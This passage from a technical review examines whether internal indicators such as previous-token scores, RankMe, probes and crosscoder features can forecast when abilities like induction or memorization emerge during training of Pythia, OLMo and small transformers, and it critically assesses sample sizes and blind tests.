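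The narrow spread between seeds limits how much there was to forecast. The ratio between the slowest and fastest runs was 1.31, just above Howe's registered minimum of 1.3. A forecaster who ignored the models' internals and predicted step 6,525 for every run would have been off by at most 875 steps, or about 13%. Finding that midpoint would require a few earlier runs, but Howe's rule needs earlier runs too.

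The previous-token rule was considerably more precise. Howe used seeds 1 to 15 to set the width of the forecast intervals and tested them on the other 15 seeds. The intervals had a median width of 300 steps, about a sixth of the range of the events, and all 15 events fell inside them. The internal measurement made the forecasts more precise, but they could be made only after most of the time to the event had passed.

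### Two blind tests

Howe then froze the rule, which predicts that if the previous-token score reaches 0.10 at step $t$, copying will appear between steps $t + 825$ and $t + 1{,}125$. Howe committed the rule to the public repository and scored it once on each of two new sets of runs.

The first set used a wider model (320 numbers per token instead of 256) and a language with less repetition. The frozen interval contained all ten events, and passing required at least seven. The second set used the original model with a different language, and the interval contained nine of ten events.

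| Runs | Able to learn induction | Blocked | False alarms | Rank correlation | Median lead (steps) | Events inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 30 seeds | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0.977 | 975 | 15 of 15 held out |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.988 | 1,012 | 10 of 10 |
| New language | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.952 | 987.5 | 9 of 10 |
| Trap language, previous-token alarm | 10 | 10 | 10 | not given | not given | not scored |
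| Trap language, combined alarm | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.000 | 1,900 | not scored |

This is a better test than any in the indicator studies from 2022 and 2023, because nothing could be adjusted after the outcomes were known. But the samples are small. With 19 of 20 events inside the interval, the true coverage could be as low as 78%, and with no false alarms in six blocked runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

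The new settings were also closer to the old ones than they sound. The second came from the same generator with a different seed, although Howe's abstract calls it "an entirely different language". The new seed changed which tokens tend to follow which, but not the kind of structure. Neither test changed the learning rate or the batch size, and the delay of 975 steps no longer held when Howe later changed those.

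### A language built to cause false alarms

As mentioned earlier, the previous-token alarm was wrong on all ten blocked runs in one language. Howe designed that language to make the rule fail. The odds for the next token depend on the current token and on one bit of information about the token before it, so a model gains by looking one token back even if nothing ever repeats. Building the language took three attempts. In the first version, the models couldn't learn the extra structure, so a previous-token head would not have helped them. In the second, they had so much to learn that induction did not appear before the run ended.

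The version that worked gave its ten false alarms between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted them in the registration. They are probably the most useful result in the paper, because they show how a rule with a perfect record can fail completely when the training text changes.

The combined rule described earlier solved this problem by also requiring a small early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The copying signal alone also gave transient false alarms, in two of ten runs. The combined rule gave none in the ten blocked runs of the trap language or the ten repetition-free runs of the first language. In the runs that could learn induction, it ranked all ten events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps (range 1,525 to 2,100). Howe registered the combined rule before seeing these runs.

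It isn't clear how much the internal score contributes to that perfect ranking. The combined alarm goes off when the later of its two signals appears. If the previous-token head formed early in these runs, as it did in the blocked ones, the behavioral signal determined the alarm's date. That would be odd, because the same kind of signal didn't predict timing in the first language. It would also mean that a tester could get the date from behavior alone and would need the internal score only to rule out false alarms. A list of which signal came last in each run would settle the question.

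The frozen interval from the blind tests would also have missed all ten events in the trap language, because the leads were longer. The interval ended 1,125 steps after the alarm, and every event came at least 1,525 steps after the combined alarm. This fits what Singh and colleagues found, since the rest of the circuit needs time to form, and how much time depends on what else the model has to learn from the data.

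### Predicting the date before training starts

Aoyama and Wilcox had a simpler way of forecasting induction, which Howe treats as the strongest published baseline. It needs no checkpoints at all. The current version, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, gives the number of training steps $U$ before induction heads start to form as

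$$U = e^{\alpha} B^{\beta} C^{\gamma},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each. With induction heads measured by prefix matching, the fitted values are $\alpha = 13.26$, $\beta = -0.369$ and $\gamma = -0.616$. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23%, and doubling the sequence length cuts it by about 35%. In tokens the change comes later in both cases, because each step covers twice as much text.

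For Pythia's settings (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), the formula gives about step 409. Howe found the prefix-matching score still near zero at step 512, so this estimate is at least a fifth too early, even though Pythia models were among those used to fit the formula. For OLMo 2 7B's settings (1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens), the formula gives about step 267, or 1.1 billion tokens. If that is roughly right, induction appeared soon after the 1-billion-token checkpoint that Howe measured, and the true lead in OLMo 2 was a small fraction of the 20 billion tokens between Howe's two checkpoints.

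Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models, of which 29 were GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters, each trained on 1 billion tokens, and six were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Model size made no detectable difference. When they fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation, depending on which seven they held out.

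That figure is somewhat optimistic. All six Pythia models share one batch size and sequence length, so when one is held out, its result can usually be predicted from the other five. The same probably applies to GPT-2 models of different sizes that share their settings. A fairer test would hold out all models with the same combination of settings together.

Aoyama and colleagues also trained six of the combinations with three seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was 2% to 16% of the step count. Across the combinations, induction formed anywhere from about step 800 (512 sequences of 1,024 tokens) to about step 20,000 (16 sequences of 64 tokens). So most of the variation in when induction forms comes from settings developers choose before training, and the seed adds a little.

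They can also predict whether induction heads form at all, from two properties of the training text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four (the second A and the second E) are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

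They trained 60 models on text generated with chosen values of both and fitted a boundary:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 0.4, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.22, so text like the example should produce induction heads. The models used sequences of only 64 tokens, and their text resembled English only in which tokens tend to follow which, so the exact numbers are unlikely to apply to a full-scale run.

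The formula gives every seed of a configuration the same date, so it can't explain the spread among Howe's 30 runs. The internal alarm can, but only after the previous-token head has formed, and only with an offset calibrated on similar runs. A developer could sensibly use the formula to decide when to save checkpoints more often, then use the alarm to narrow the date. For induction in a large run, the formula is probably enough on its own. An internal indicator would be more useful for an ability whose timing varies widely between seeds.

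### Replication, and the trouble with real text

No other group appears to have repeated Howe's seed runs or blind tests by early December 2026. The closest outside support is evidence for the order of events. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked a small language model during training. The previous-token scores of two first-layer heads began to rise in the stage from step 6,500 to 8,500, and the prefix-matching scores of the two induction heads rose in the next stage, from step 8,500 to 17,000. They described this order after the fact and made no forecasts.

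The dated forecasts therefore rest on one author's runs, with two-layer models and artificial languages. In a two-layer model, the previous-token head is useful only in the first layer, so Howe's rule uses only that layer. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, a tester has to decide which layers count as early. With more heads, the highest score is also more likely to pass 0.10 for reasons unrelated to induction.

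The artificial languages are the more serious limit, because ordinary text is probably closer to the trap language than to the first one. "Going to" and "according to", for example, are usually followed by different words. Looking one token back helps predict those words even when nothing repeats, so a model trained on English text should form previous-token heads even if something prevents it from learning induction. I therefore expect the simple alarm to fail on blocked runs with real text, and Howe's combined rule has never been tested on one.

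Aoyama and colleagues may already have suitable runs. They trained models on natural text with sequences of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and these models never formed induction heads. Someone could run both alarms on the 16-token models, but would first have to raise the threshold, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens already has a previous-token score of 0.16.

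## Tests of probes and representation geometry on Pythia and OLMo

For abilities whose mechanisms are less well understood than induction's, researchers have tried general indicators, mainly RankMe, linear probes and learned features. None of the studies below froze a rule based on such an indicator and scored it blind on new language model runs. Most test only whether the indicator changes before the behavior does.

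### RankMe in small models

In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa trained five transformers with 405,000 to 85 million parameters, one run per size. (The six-size results mentioned earlier come from a different paper.) Each model learned eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, giving 24 abilities per model and 120 emergence events. An ability counted as present once accuracy stayed above 10% for five checkpoints in a row. The tasks Billa calls easy (copying, reversing, comparing numbers and parity) nearly always emerged within 1,000 steps. Most of the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication) took thousands of steps, and the largest multiplications took 40,000 to 56,000.

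Billa then asked how often RankMe changed before the behavior.

| Model size | All tasks | Hard tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 87.5% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25.2 million | 25% | 75% |
| 85 million | not given | not given |

Each model size has four hard tasks, so 75% means three out of four, and the hard-task column is based on about 16 cases. The figures for the 25.2-million-parameter model also conflict. If RankMe changed first on three of the model's four hard tasks, the rate for all eight tasks must be at least 37.5%, but Billa reports 25%.

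The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as the behavior in 23 of 24 cases and afterward in the other. All 24 cases come from the smallest model, so this result is weak evidence about larger ones. The curvature of the loss changed first in 17% of cases. The two gradient measures changed first more often, in about 50% and 62% of cases, but less consistently than RankMe.

To decide which series changed first, Billa computed the change in each between neighboring checkpoints, then correlated the two sets of changes at every shift of up to 20 checkpoints in either direction. RankMe counted as coming first if the strongest match had an absolute correlation above 0.3 and put the RankMe change earlier. Finding this match requires the complete series, so it isn't a forecast. It can also put RankMe first by chance, since 20 of the 41 possible shifts do so.

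The 20-checkpoint limit on the shift makes the result harder to interpret. RankMe collapses in the first 200 steps in every model and for every task, and checkpoints are 100 steps apart then, so the analysis can connect the collapse only to behavior up to about step 2,200. At the middle difficulty, every hard task emerged at step 2,500 or later. For those tasks, the measured lead probably came from a later part of the RankMe curve or from a match with some small early change in the behavioral score. Billa gives a median lead of about 700 steps for the smallest model but doesn't say which feature of the curve a monitor should look for.

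Every model acquired every ability, so the experiment also has no runs on which RankMe could raise a false alarm.

### Which ability comes next

Billa tested whether early RankMe values predict the order in which abilities emerge. He measured concordance, the share of task pairs that the indicator puts in the right order, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Pairs compared | Concordance |
|---|---|
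| One easy task and one hard task | 88% |
| Two hard tasks | 78% |
| Two easy tasks | 27% |
| Pairs whose order differs between model sizes | 26% |

The 88% reflects the split between easy and hard tasks, which is already clear from the task definitions. Billa attributes most of the 78% to sorting being obviously the easiest of the hard tasks and multiplication obviously the hardest.

A developer who had already trained a smaller model could do better without looking inside the new one. According to Billa's table of emergence steps, the four hard tasks emerged in the same order in all four larger models, at every level of difficulty. The smallest model had a different order, learning addition before sorting, for example. Copying the order from the next smaller model gets 22 of 24 pairs of hard tasks right at the middle difficulty, or 92%. The comparison with the 78% is rough because Billa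 may have counted pairs differently.

Copying necessarily fails on pairs that change order, and this is where an internal indicator would be most useful. RankMe got only 26% of them right. Reversing the rule would raise this to 74%, but that would be choosing the rule after seeing the results. Among the hard tasks, all the order changes also involve the smallest model. A reversed rule would need to be tested on a new set of runs.

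Billa also tested 13 indicators as early warnings, including the timing of the RankMe collapse and the speed of the recovery. None preceded the behavior in more than 69% of cases across all model sizes. Billa concludes that the paper describes the geometry of emergence and does not offer a prediction tool.

### The same measurement on Pythia

Billa repeated the RankMe measurements on the deduplicated versions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at all 154 checkpoints, and on Pythia-2.8B at 17 checkpoints. Seven prompt sets covered grammar, word analogies, arithmetic, learning from examples, factual recall, logic and ordinary text.

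RankMe again collapsed early, falling by 50% to 75% between step 0 and steps 64 to 128, then partly recovered. The seven prompt sets also ranked in the same order by final RankMe in both smaller models. But all seven reached their minimum at about the same time, between steps 32 and 256, so the collapse can't show which ability will come first.

RankMe's lead over behavior did not carry over to Pythia. In Pythia-160M, RankMe changed after the behavior. In Pythia-410M, the results were mixed and the correlations had inconsistent signs. The Pythia-2.8B test is the strongest evidence against a lead, because Billa chose its checkpoints, from steps 50,000 to 80,000, to surround a known jump in arithmetic at about step 65,000. Across that window, RankMe declined steadily for all seven prompt sets, and nothing distinguished arithmetic from the rest. A signal before step 50,000 remains possible.

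Billa's main explanation is that the test prompts don't match the training data. The small models trained on text just like their test prompts, such as "ADD 23 45 =". Pythia trained on a broad mix of text with no boundaries between tasks, but Billa wrote its prompts to match human categories such as "logic". The activations on those prompts may therefore reflect many things besides the ability being tested.

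A simpler possible explanation is noise. The prompt sets range from 16 items for learning from examples to 200 for arithmetic, whereas Billa tested each ability in the small models on 1,000 items. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a behavioral score from 16 items has about eight times the sampling error of one from 1,000. Taking differences between neighboring checkpoints makes the noise worse.

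Neither explanation fits all the sets. RankMe in the small models came from 200 examples per task, the same number as in Pythia's arithmetic and ordinary-text sets, so sample size can't explain a noisier RankMe for those two. The ordinary-text set comes from the Pile, so it matches Pythia's training data well. Billa's explanation would gain support if RankMe came first on that set and not on the others, but Billa doesn't break down the results by set. Rerunning the analysis with several hundred prompts per set would take little compute.

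Timing may also explain part of the difference. In the small models, the hard tasks emerged long after the collapse, so there was time for RankMe to change first. But some of Pythia's abilities emerge almost immediately. Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia-1B went from near chance to above 90% on subject–verb agreement between about steps 64 and 2,000. This is more like Billa's easy tasks, for which RankMe rarely changed first in the larger models.

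### Three phases, and what follows from them

Li and colleagues measured representation geometry throughout training in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion, using about 10,000 samples of ordinary web text per measurement. In both families, effective dimension collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, then expanded two- or threefold, then contracted slowly. Billa also saw the slow contraction in Pythia-2.8B.

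They then compared the phases with behavior in five Pythia sizes. To measure memorization, they correlated each model's probabilities with those of a lookup table that predicts each token from the longest matching phrase in the training data. Memorization rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, then rose suddenly, mostly during the contraction. Accuracy on SciQ improved steadily through both phases.

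This suggests a rule that factual question answering takes off once RankMe starts to fall. Li and colleagues did not test such a rule, and they call their findings "primarily correlational". A forecaster could recognize RankMe's peak, like its minimum, only after it had passed. In OLMo 2 7B, the dimension expanded and contracted again later in training, so a contraction doesn't mark a unique point. The five Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, so they are weak evidence that the match in timing would hold elsewhere.

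Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a toy linear network that sorts inputs into classes and involves no language. This required some classes to be much more common than others and the network to have fewer dimensions than classes. Removing either condition eliminated the contraction. A language model always meets both, because some tokens are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the activations have dimensions. The phases may therefore follow from the training objective and the token counts. If so, they would appear in a new model whether or not it was going to learn arithmetic, so they couldn't be used to predict whether it will.

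One of their fine-tuning results looks more like a prediction, but the number of training steps predicted it just as well as RankMe did. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on one set of conversations and, separately, on another, and a language-model judge compared the answers. The judge preferred answers from the models fine-tuned on the first set 14% of the time for earlier checkpoints and 9% for later ones, which had higher RankMe.

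### A probe that starts at its ceiling

Xun's probes were already near a perfect score at step 1,000 in all six Pythia sizes, but the models' own answers improved much more slowly. To evaluate those answers, Xun measured how far the correct answer token's score exceeded the best competing token's and computed an AUROC from that margin, where 0.5 is chance.

| Step | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
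| 1,000 | 0.647 | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.524 |
| 2,000 | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.481 | 0.512 |
| 4,000 | 0.478 | 0.519 | 0.493 | 0.632 |
| 8,000 | 0.527 | 0.621 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| 16,000 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.662 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.791 | 0.875 | 0.752 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.815 |
| 143,000 | 0.711 | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.909 |

If a probe AUROC of 0.95 sets off the alarm and the event is the model's own answers reaching 0.85, the alarm goes off at step 1,000 in all four models. The event follows 31,000 steps later in the 6.9B model, 63,000 steps later in the 2.8B model and 142,000 steps later in the 12B model. It never happens in the 1B model, so that alarm is false. The lead times are long, but a forecaster who raised an alarm for every model at step 1,000 without measuring anything would have the same record.

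No choice of threshold fixes this, because the probe scores vary only between 0.990 and 1, and differences that small are mostly noise from a limited number of test items. A rank correlation needs scores that differ between runs, and these hardly do. Probe accuracy is at its ceiling from the first checkpoint, which shows only that whatever the probe detects was present by then. It therefore could not have settled Xun's registered question about when steerability sets in.

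Xun concludes that answers develop later in larger models. The table doesn't clearly support this, since the 6.9B model passes 0.85 before the 2.8B model does and the 1B model never passes it. Both registered hypotheses came out indeterminate. Xun reports the same pattern in a replication on two OLMo 2 sizes, with probes at their ceiling from the earliest checkpoint, but with weaker effects. The paper gives no numbers for this replication, which scored "weak" under the frozen rule.

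Another of Xun's measurements, the average size of the activations' component along the direction the probe had found, did keep changing. Between step 1,000 and the end of training, it grew threefold in the 1B model, whose answers improved least, and 38- to 57-fold in the three larger models. This comparison covers only four models and uses their final checkpoints. Activations can also grow for reasons unrelated to the property, so a forecaster should first divide the component's size by the activations' overall size.

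### Whether surface cues explain the ceiling

Xun reports neither an untrained baseline nor a control task, so the published results can't show whether the models had learned something by step 1,000 or the input text revealed the answer. Other studies of the same model families have found both.

In one case, the probe's dates depended closely on the test sentences. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, trained four kinds of probe on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart. It also trained a classifier that saw only which words each sentence contained, without using a language model.

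| What the probe detects | Accuracy from the words alone | Step at which the probe reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative adjectives | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 |
| Grammatical errors | 59% | 6,000 |

The easier the sentences were to separate by their words, the earlier the probe succeeded. Someone could have predicted the order of these four dates before training the model.

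Reblitz-Richardson then tested whether the third probe had learned more than words. The sentences included "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The probe was trained on three kinds of sentence and tested on a fourth, which shared almost no key words with them. Its accuracy rose from 55% to about 82% over the first 9,000 steps, while a classifier given only the words stayed near 60%. So the model learned something beyond the words in that period, and this harder test could roughly date it. The study never asked the model a moral question, so there is no behavior to compare that date with.

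A probe can also score above chance on an untrained network. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a large vector to the activations of one sentence out of nine in OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the model reached 89.6%. Training explains only part of the probe's early lead, since the same probe scored 37.2% on the network with random weights, because the network's architecture passes the disturbance along to later tokens. The timing of the behavior also depended on the setup. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model found the right sentence only 37.7% of the time. They had picked the layer-0 setting after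 looking at the results for other settings.

He and colleagues ran the controls and still found an early gap. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural was nearly perfect by step 512, when the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers stayed near chance, so surface cues don't explain the result.

He and colleagues trace the gap between probe and behavior to the readout, the last matrix of weights. The activations already separate singular from plural, but the readout has not yet learned to turn that difference into a preference for the right word. They tested this by training 31-million-parameter models that differed in how fast the readout learned. The gap closed by step 2,048 when the readout learned at a quarter of the normal rate, and by step 1,024 in the other runs. These are single runs at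 a tiny scale, but the probe's lead over behavior depended on a training setting, so a lead measured on one recipe could be wrong for a model whose readout has a different learning rate. He and colleagues name forecasting as a next step but do not attempt it.

### Probes that still have room to improve

Some probes start with low accuracy and improve throughout training, which makes them more promising as indicators. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests Pythia models with a list of six names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. Random guessing among the six tasks would be right 17% of the time. The table shows results from 400 trials at each of four Pythia-1.4B checkpoints. The right-hand column covers only the trials the model got wrong.

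| Step | Model's answer correct | Probe correct when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 23% |
| 8,000 | 20% | 23% |
| 32,000 | 24% | 51% |
| 143,000 | 32% | 83% |

Probe accuracy rises sharply between steps 8,000 and 32,000, and the accuracy of the model's answers rises later and more slowly. In the 160- and 410-million-parameter models, probe accuracy stayed near the guessing rate throughout, so it at least distinguishes between models. But Pythia-1.4B ends training with only 32% of its answers correct. A forecast from the probe that the model would learn the task would have been wrong, unless longer training would have been enough. Ravulapalli and Chadha also chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, which could account for some of the rise in probe accuracy.

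They raise a more basic objection to comparing a probe with a model's answers. The probe trains on labeled examples, while the model just gives its highest-scoring answer. If a model always scored one task too high, for instance, a classifier trained on its scores could learn to correct for that. They therefore trained a second classifier on only the model's scores for the candidate answers. On the trials that the finished Pythia-1.4B got wrong, this classifier was right 18% of the time, compared with 14% for one trained on the final activations. The test was small, with 20 training examples per answer, and both classifiers did poorly. Still, anyone claiming that a probe gives early warning should show that it beats a classifier trained on the model's output scores, which are available without looking inside the model.

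The study found a similar rise in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 13 billion parameters. The code for those results was not released, so readers can't check how the layers were chosen.

A truth probe on OLMo 3 checkpoints behaves in much the same way. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the probe's error in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. A change this large could in principle help forecast when a capability will appear. But the error falls steadily during training, as the loss does, so the probe would first have to forecast better than the loss.

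To detect changes in probes whose accuracy has reached its ceiling, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to make the probe fail. For the moral-word probe, accuracy stayed near 95% from step 4,000 on, while the tolerated noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 by step 36,000. Most of this drop came from the size of the activations, since a fixed amount of noise does more damage where activations are small. After rescaling by activation size, tolerance hardly changed, at 13.8 and 15.0.

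### When features form

Crosscoders show in more detail what changes inside a model, but studies that use them mostly explain changes after the fact. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features across training snapshots and found that most begin to form around a specific point, with more complex ones appearing later. They describe a phase of learning statistics followed by one of learning features, and link features to performance by tracing which ones contribute to the model's answers.

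Bayazit and colleagues' results for Pythia-1B are consistent with this. After 1 billion training tokens, the features that mattered most for agreement responded to particular words or word fragments, such as "woman" or the ending "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, some features responded to whole groups of nouns. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features at 6 billion tokens often responded to a single language, and by 341 billion many responded to the same grammatical role in several languages.

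New features kept forming in Pythia-1B between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy on the agreement test had stopped improving. A monitor that treated each new grammatical feature as a sign of coming improvement would have raised alarms throughout that period. Bayazit and colleagues did not score any predictions.

He and colleagues dated the change in the readout to a short window in Pythia, between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. They found the same window with 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted. In OLMo 2 7B, the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The Pythia window overlaps the interval between public checkpoints in which induction heads appear. So much changes in that window that nearly any indicator that moves then will seem to accompany several new abilities.

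One of the feature studies scored a prediction. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features separately from seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched the features across checkpoints. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. Removing them together raised the loss by 0.90 nats in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger. The researchers then used six properties measured at step 1,000, such as how often a feature is active, to predict which features would be in this group, with an AUROC of 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger.

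These scores come from fitting on four-fifths of a model's features and testing on the rest. The fit uses outcomes from the end of the same training run, which aren't available at step 1,000. The target also overlaps with the predictor. A feature counted as persistent if it was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints from step 1,000 on, and many persistent features already existed at step 1,000 (73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger). Fitting the rule on Pythia-160M and applying it unchanged to Pythia-410M would remove the first problem, and the data for this already exist. The rule would still predict only which features last, not what the model will be able to do.

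## Predicting memorization and benchmark scores from partly trained models

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to forecast a finished Pythia model's behavior from its own checkpoints. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, they tried to predict which passages of the training text the finished model would be able to recite, without using its internal representations. As far as they knew, nobody had forecast any finished model's behavior from a partly trained one before. They were concerned about privacy, since a developer would want to know early that a model is going to repeat someone's personal details.

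### Which passages a finished model will recite

They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and had it continue, always taking its most likely next token. They counted the sequence as memorized if the model's next 32 tokens matched the training text exactly. They then predicted that the finished model would have memorized exactly the sequences that the checkpoint had memorized.

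The tests used one run each of Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, were not preregistered, and covered the 23 million sequences that the models had read by the earliest checkpoint. Precision is the share of the sequences flagged by the checkpoint that the finished model memorized. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorized sequences that the checkpoint had flagged.

| Step (approximate) | Share of the run | 6.9B precision | 6.9B recall | 12B precision | 12B recall |
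|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 16% | 0.919 | 0.513 | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 43,000 | 30% | 0.913 | 0.587 | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 63,000 | 44% | 0.910 | 0.658 | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 83,000 | 58% | 0.910 | 0.721 | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 103,000 | 72% | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 123,000 | 86% | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Suppose the finished 12B model memorizes 1,000 sensitive passages. The checkpoint at step 23,000 flags about 545 passages, 500 of them correctly, and misses the other 500 memorized passages. For an engineer who wants a warning, misses are worse than false alarms. Stopping on a false alarm wastes only a partial run, while a miss means paying for the full run and ending up with a model that can leak. Recall passes 0.9 only after 86% of the run, when stopping saves little.

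The rule applies the naive forecast to each sequence, so its recall is the fraction of the final model's memorized sequences that the checkpoint can already recite. Its precision is below 1 because the final model can no longer recite about 8% of the sequences the checkpoint could. To give advance warning, a forecast would have to flag sequences that the checkpoint can't recite yet.

Fully trained smaller models did no worse than partly trained large ones for similar compute. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a full run of Pythia-1.4B takes about 12% of the compute of a full run of the 12B model. Pythia-1.4B predicted the 12B model's memorized sequences with a recall of 0.554, while the 12B model's own checkpoint at 16% of the compute reached 0.500. The comparison is rough, because the checkpoint figures cover only the earliest sequences.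 It agrees with the scaling analysis in the same paper, which found that from about 10% of the full compute budget upward, the best predictor was the smallest model that could use all the available compute.

An earlier draft reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code. The 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues still states that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorization better than smaller, fully trained models do. The corrected figures don't support this claim, which may come from the draft.

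### What later work added

The position paper describes the original question as still open. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues advised engineers to move sensitive text to the front of the training order, where an early checkpoint could reveal memorization. They gave this advice because early evidence suggested that a sequence's place in the order did not affect memorization. Later studies with better methods found that models are more likely to memorize text that appears late in training. A trial run with the sensitive text at the front would therefore underestimate how much a run in the ordinary order memorizes.

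Two later studies predict memorization from the model's internals. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions for one pass through the data. When the median training loss had fallen by 95%, 20% to 40% of the way through the pass, they paused and scored how well each example's activations fitted its label. They flagged examples with a poor fit as likely to be memorized, since a model tends to memorize what it can't learn by rule. They counted an example as memorized if a privacy attack rated it at least 55 times more likely to be in the training data than not.

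Most of the flagged examples were not yet memorized at the pause, so this forecast does have a lead time. With a cutoff of zero, derived from theory instead of tuning, it caught 65.8% of the memorized examples and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others, averaged over five pairings of model and dataset. In one pairing, the model memorized only 2.8% of the examples, so at the average rates only about one flag in 13 would be correct. The internal score also hardly beat the example's own loss at the same moment, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.772 in one comparison.

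Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, went back to Pythia and found a larger gain over the loss. Their method starts from how one part of a weight update, $u$, changes the loss on a sequence $x$:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\lVert \Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi(x), u).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the step. If the update points the same way as the gradient, the cosine is positive and the loss on $x$ falls. They computed the cosine for the update from $x$ itself and for the update from other training text. In Pythia-1B, sequences that occur more than five times in the data and that the finished model memorized had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates, compared with about 0.18 for sequences it did not memorize. Updates from other text tended to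 push the loss on those frequent sequences back up, which may be why the model needs so many repetitions to memorize them.

They then trained a linear classifier to predict which sequences the finished model memorizes, using measurements from a single checkpoint. At step 10,000 of Pythia-1B, the classifier was correct on 84.4% of sequences using the loss alone, and on 90.6% using the loss and the gradient features. In Pythia-6.9B the figures were 77.3% and 88.3%. The loss is less useful for identifying memorized sequences in larger models because these models also predict unmemorized text well.

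The test set had only 128 sequences, so the gains come from eight sequences in the smaller model and fourteen in the larger. By design, half were memorized, which is far from the proportion in real training data. Like Stecher and colleagues' classifier for persistent features, this one learned from outcomes at the end of the same run, so a usable version would take its classifier weights from an older model. Eichin and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept because computing the features for the whole training set is infeasible.

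They also could not reproduce memorization for 10% to 20% of the sequences they drew from the 2023 dataset, probably because of small numerical differences. An exact match over 32 tokens fails if a single token changes, so a forecaster's labels can depend on the hardware.

### A probe that reads the current checkpoint

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, a different team from the one behind the function-vector study, wanted to avoid slow benchmark tests during training. At one checkpoint, the model answers each question in a training set eight times, and the share of correct answers becomes the label. A small network then learns to predict that share from the activations the model produces while reading the question. Each layer of the network adds in the activations $H^{(k)}$ of one layer of the model:

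$$Z^{(k)} = \text{Layer}_k\big(Z^{(k-1)} + W_k H^{(k)}\big).$$

The matrix $W_k$ reduces the activations to the network's input size, and the last layer outputs the predicted share. At later checkpoints, the model only has to process new questions, without generating answers.

The network separated the questions that OLMo 3 7B gets right at least half the time from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.789 over six benchmarks of math, code, reasoning and general knowledge. A linear probe reached 0.581, and a line fitted to the model's loss on the question reached 0.580. The network's AUROC was highest on HumanEval, a coding test (0.914), and lowest on MMLU (0.674). These results come from single training runs, without error bars or preregistration.

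Accuracy held up when Liu and colleagues trained the network on an early checkpoint and applied it to a much later one.

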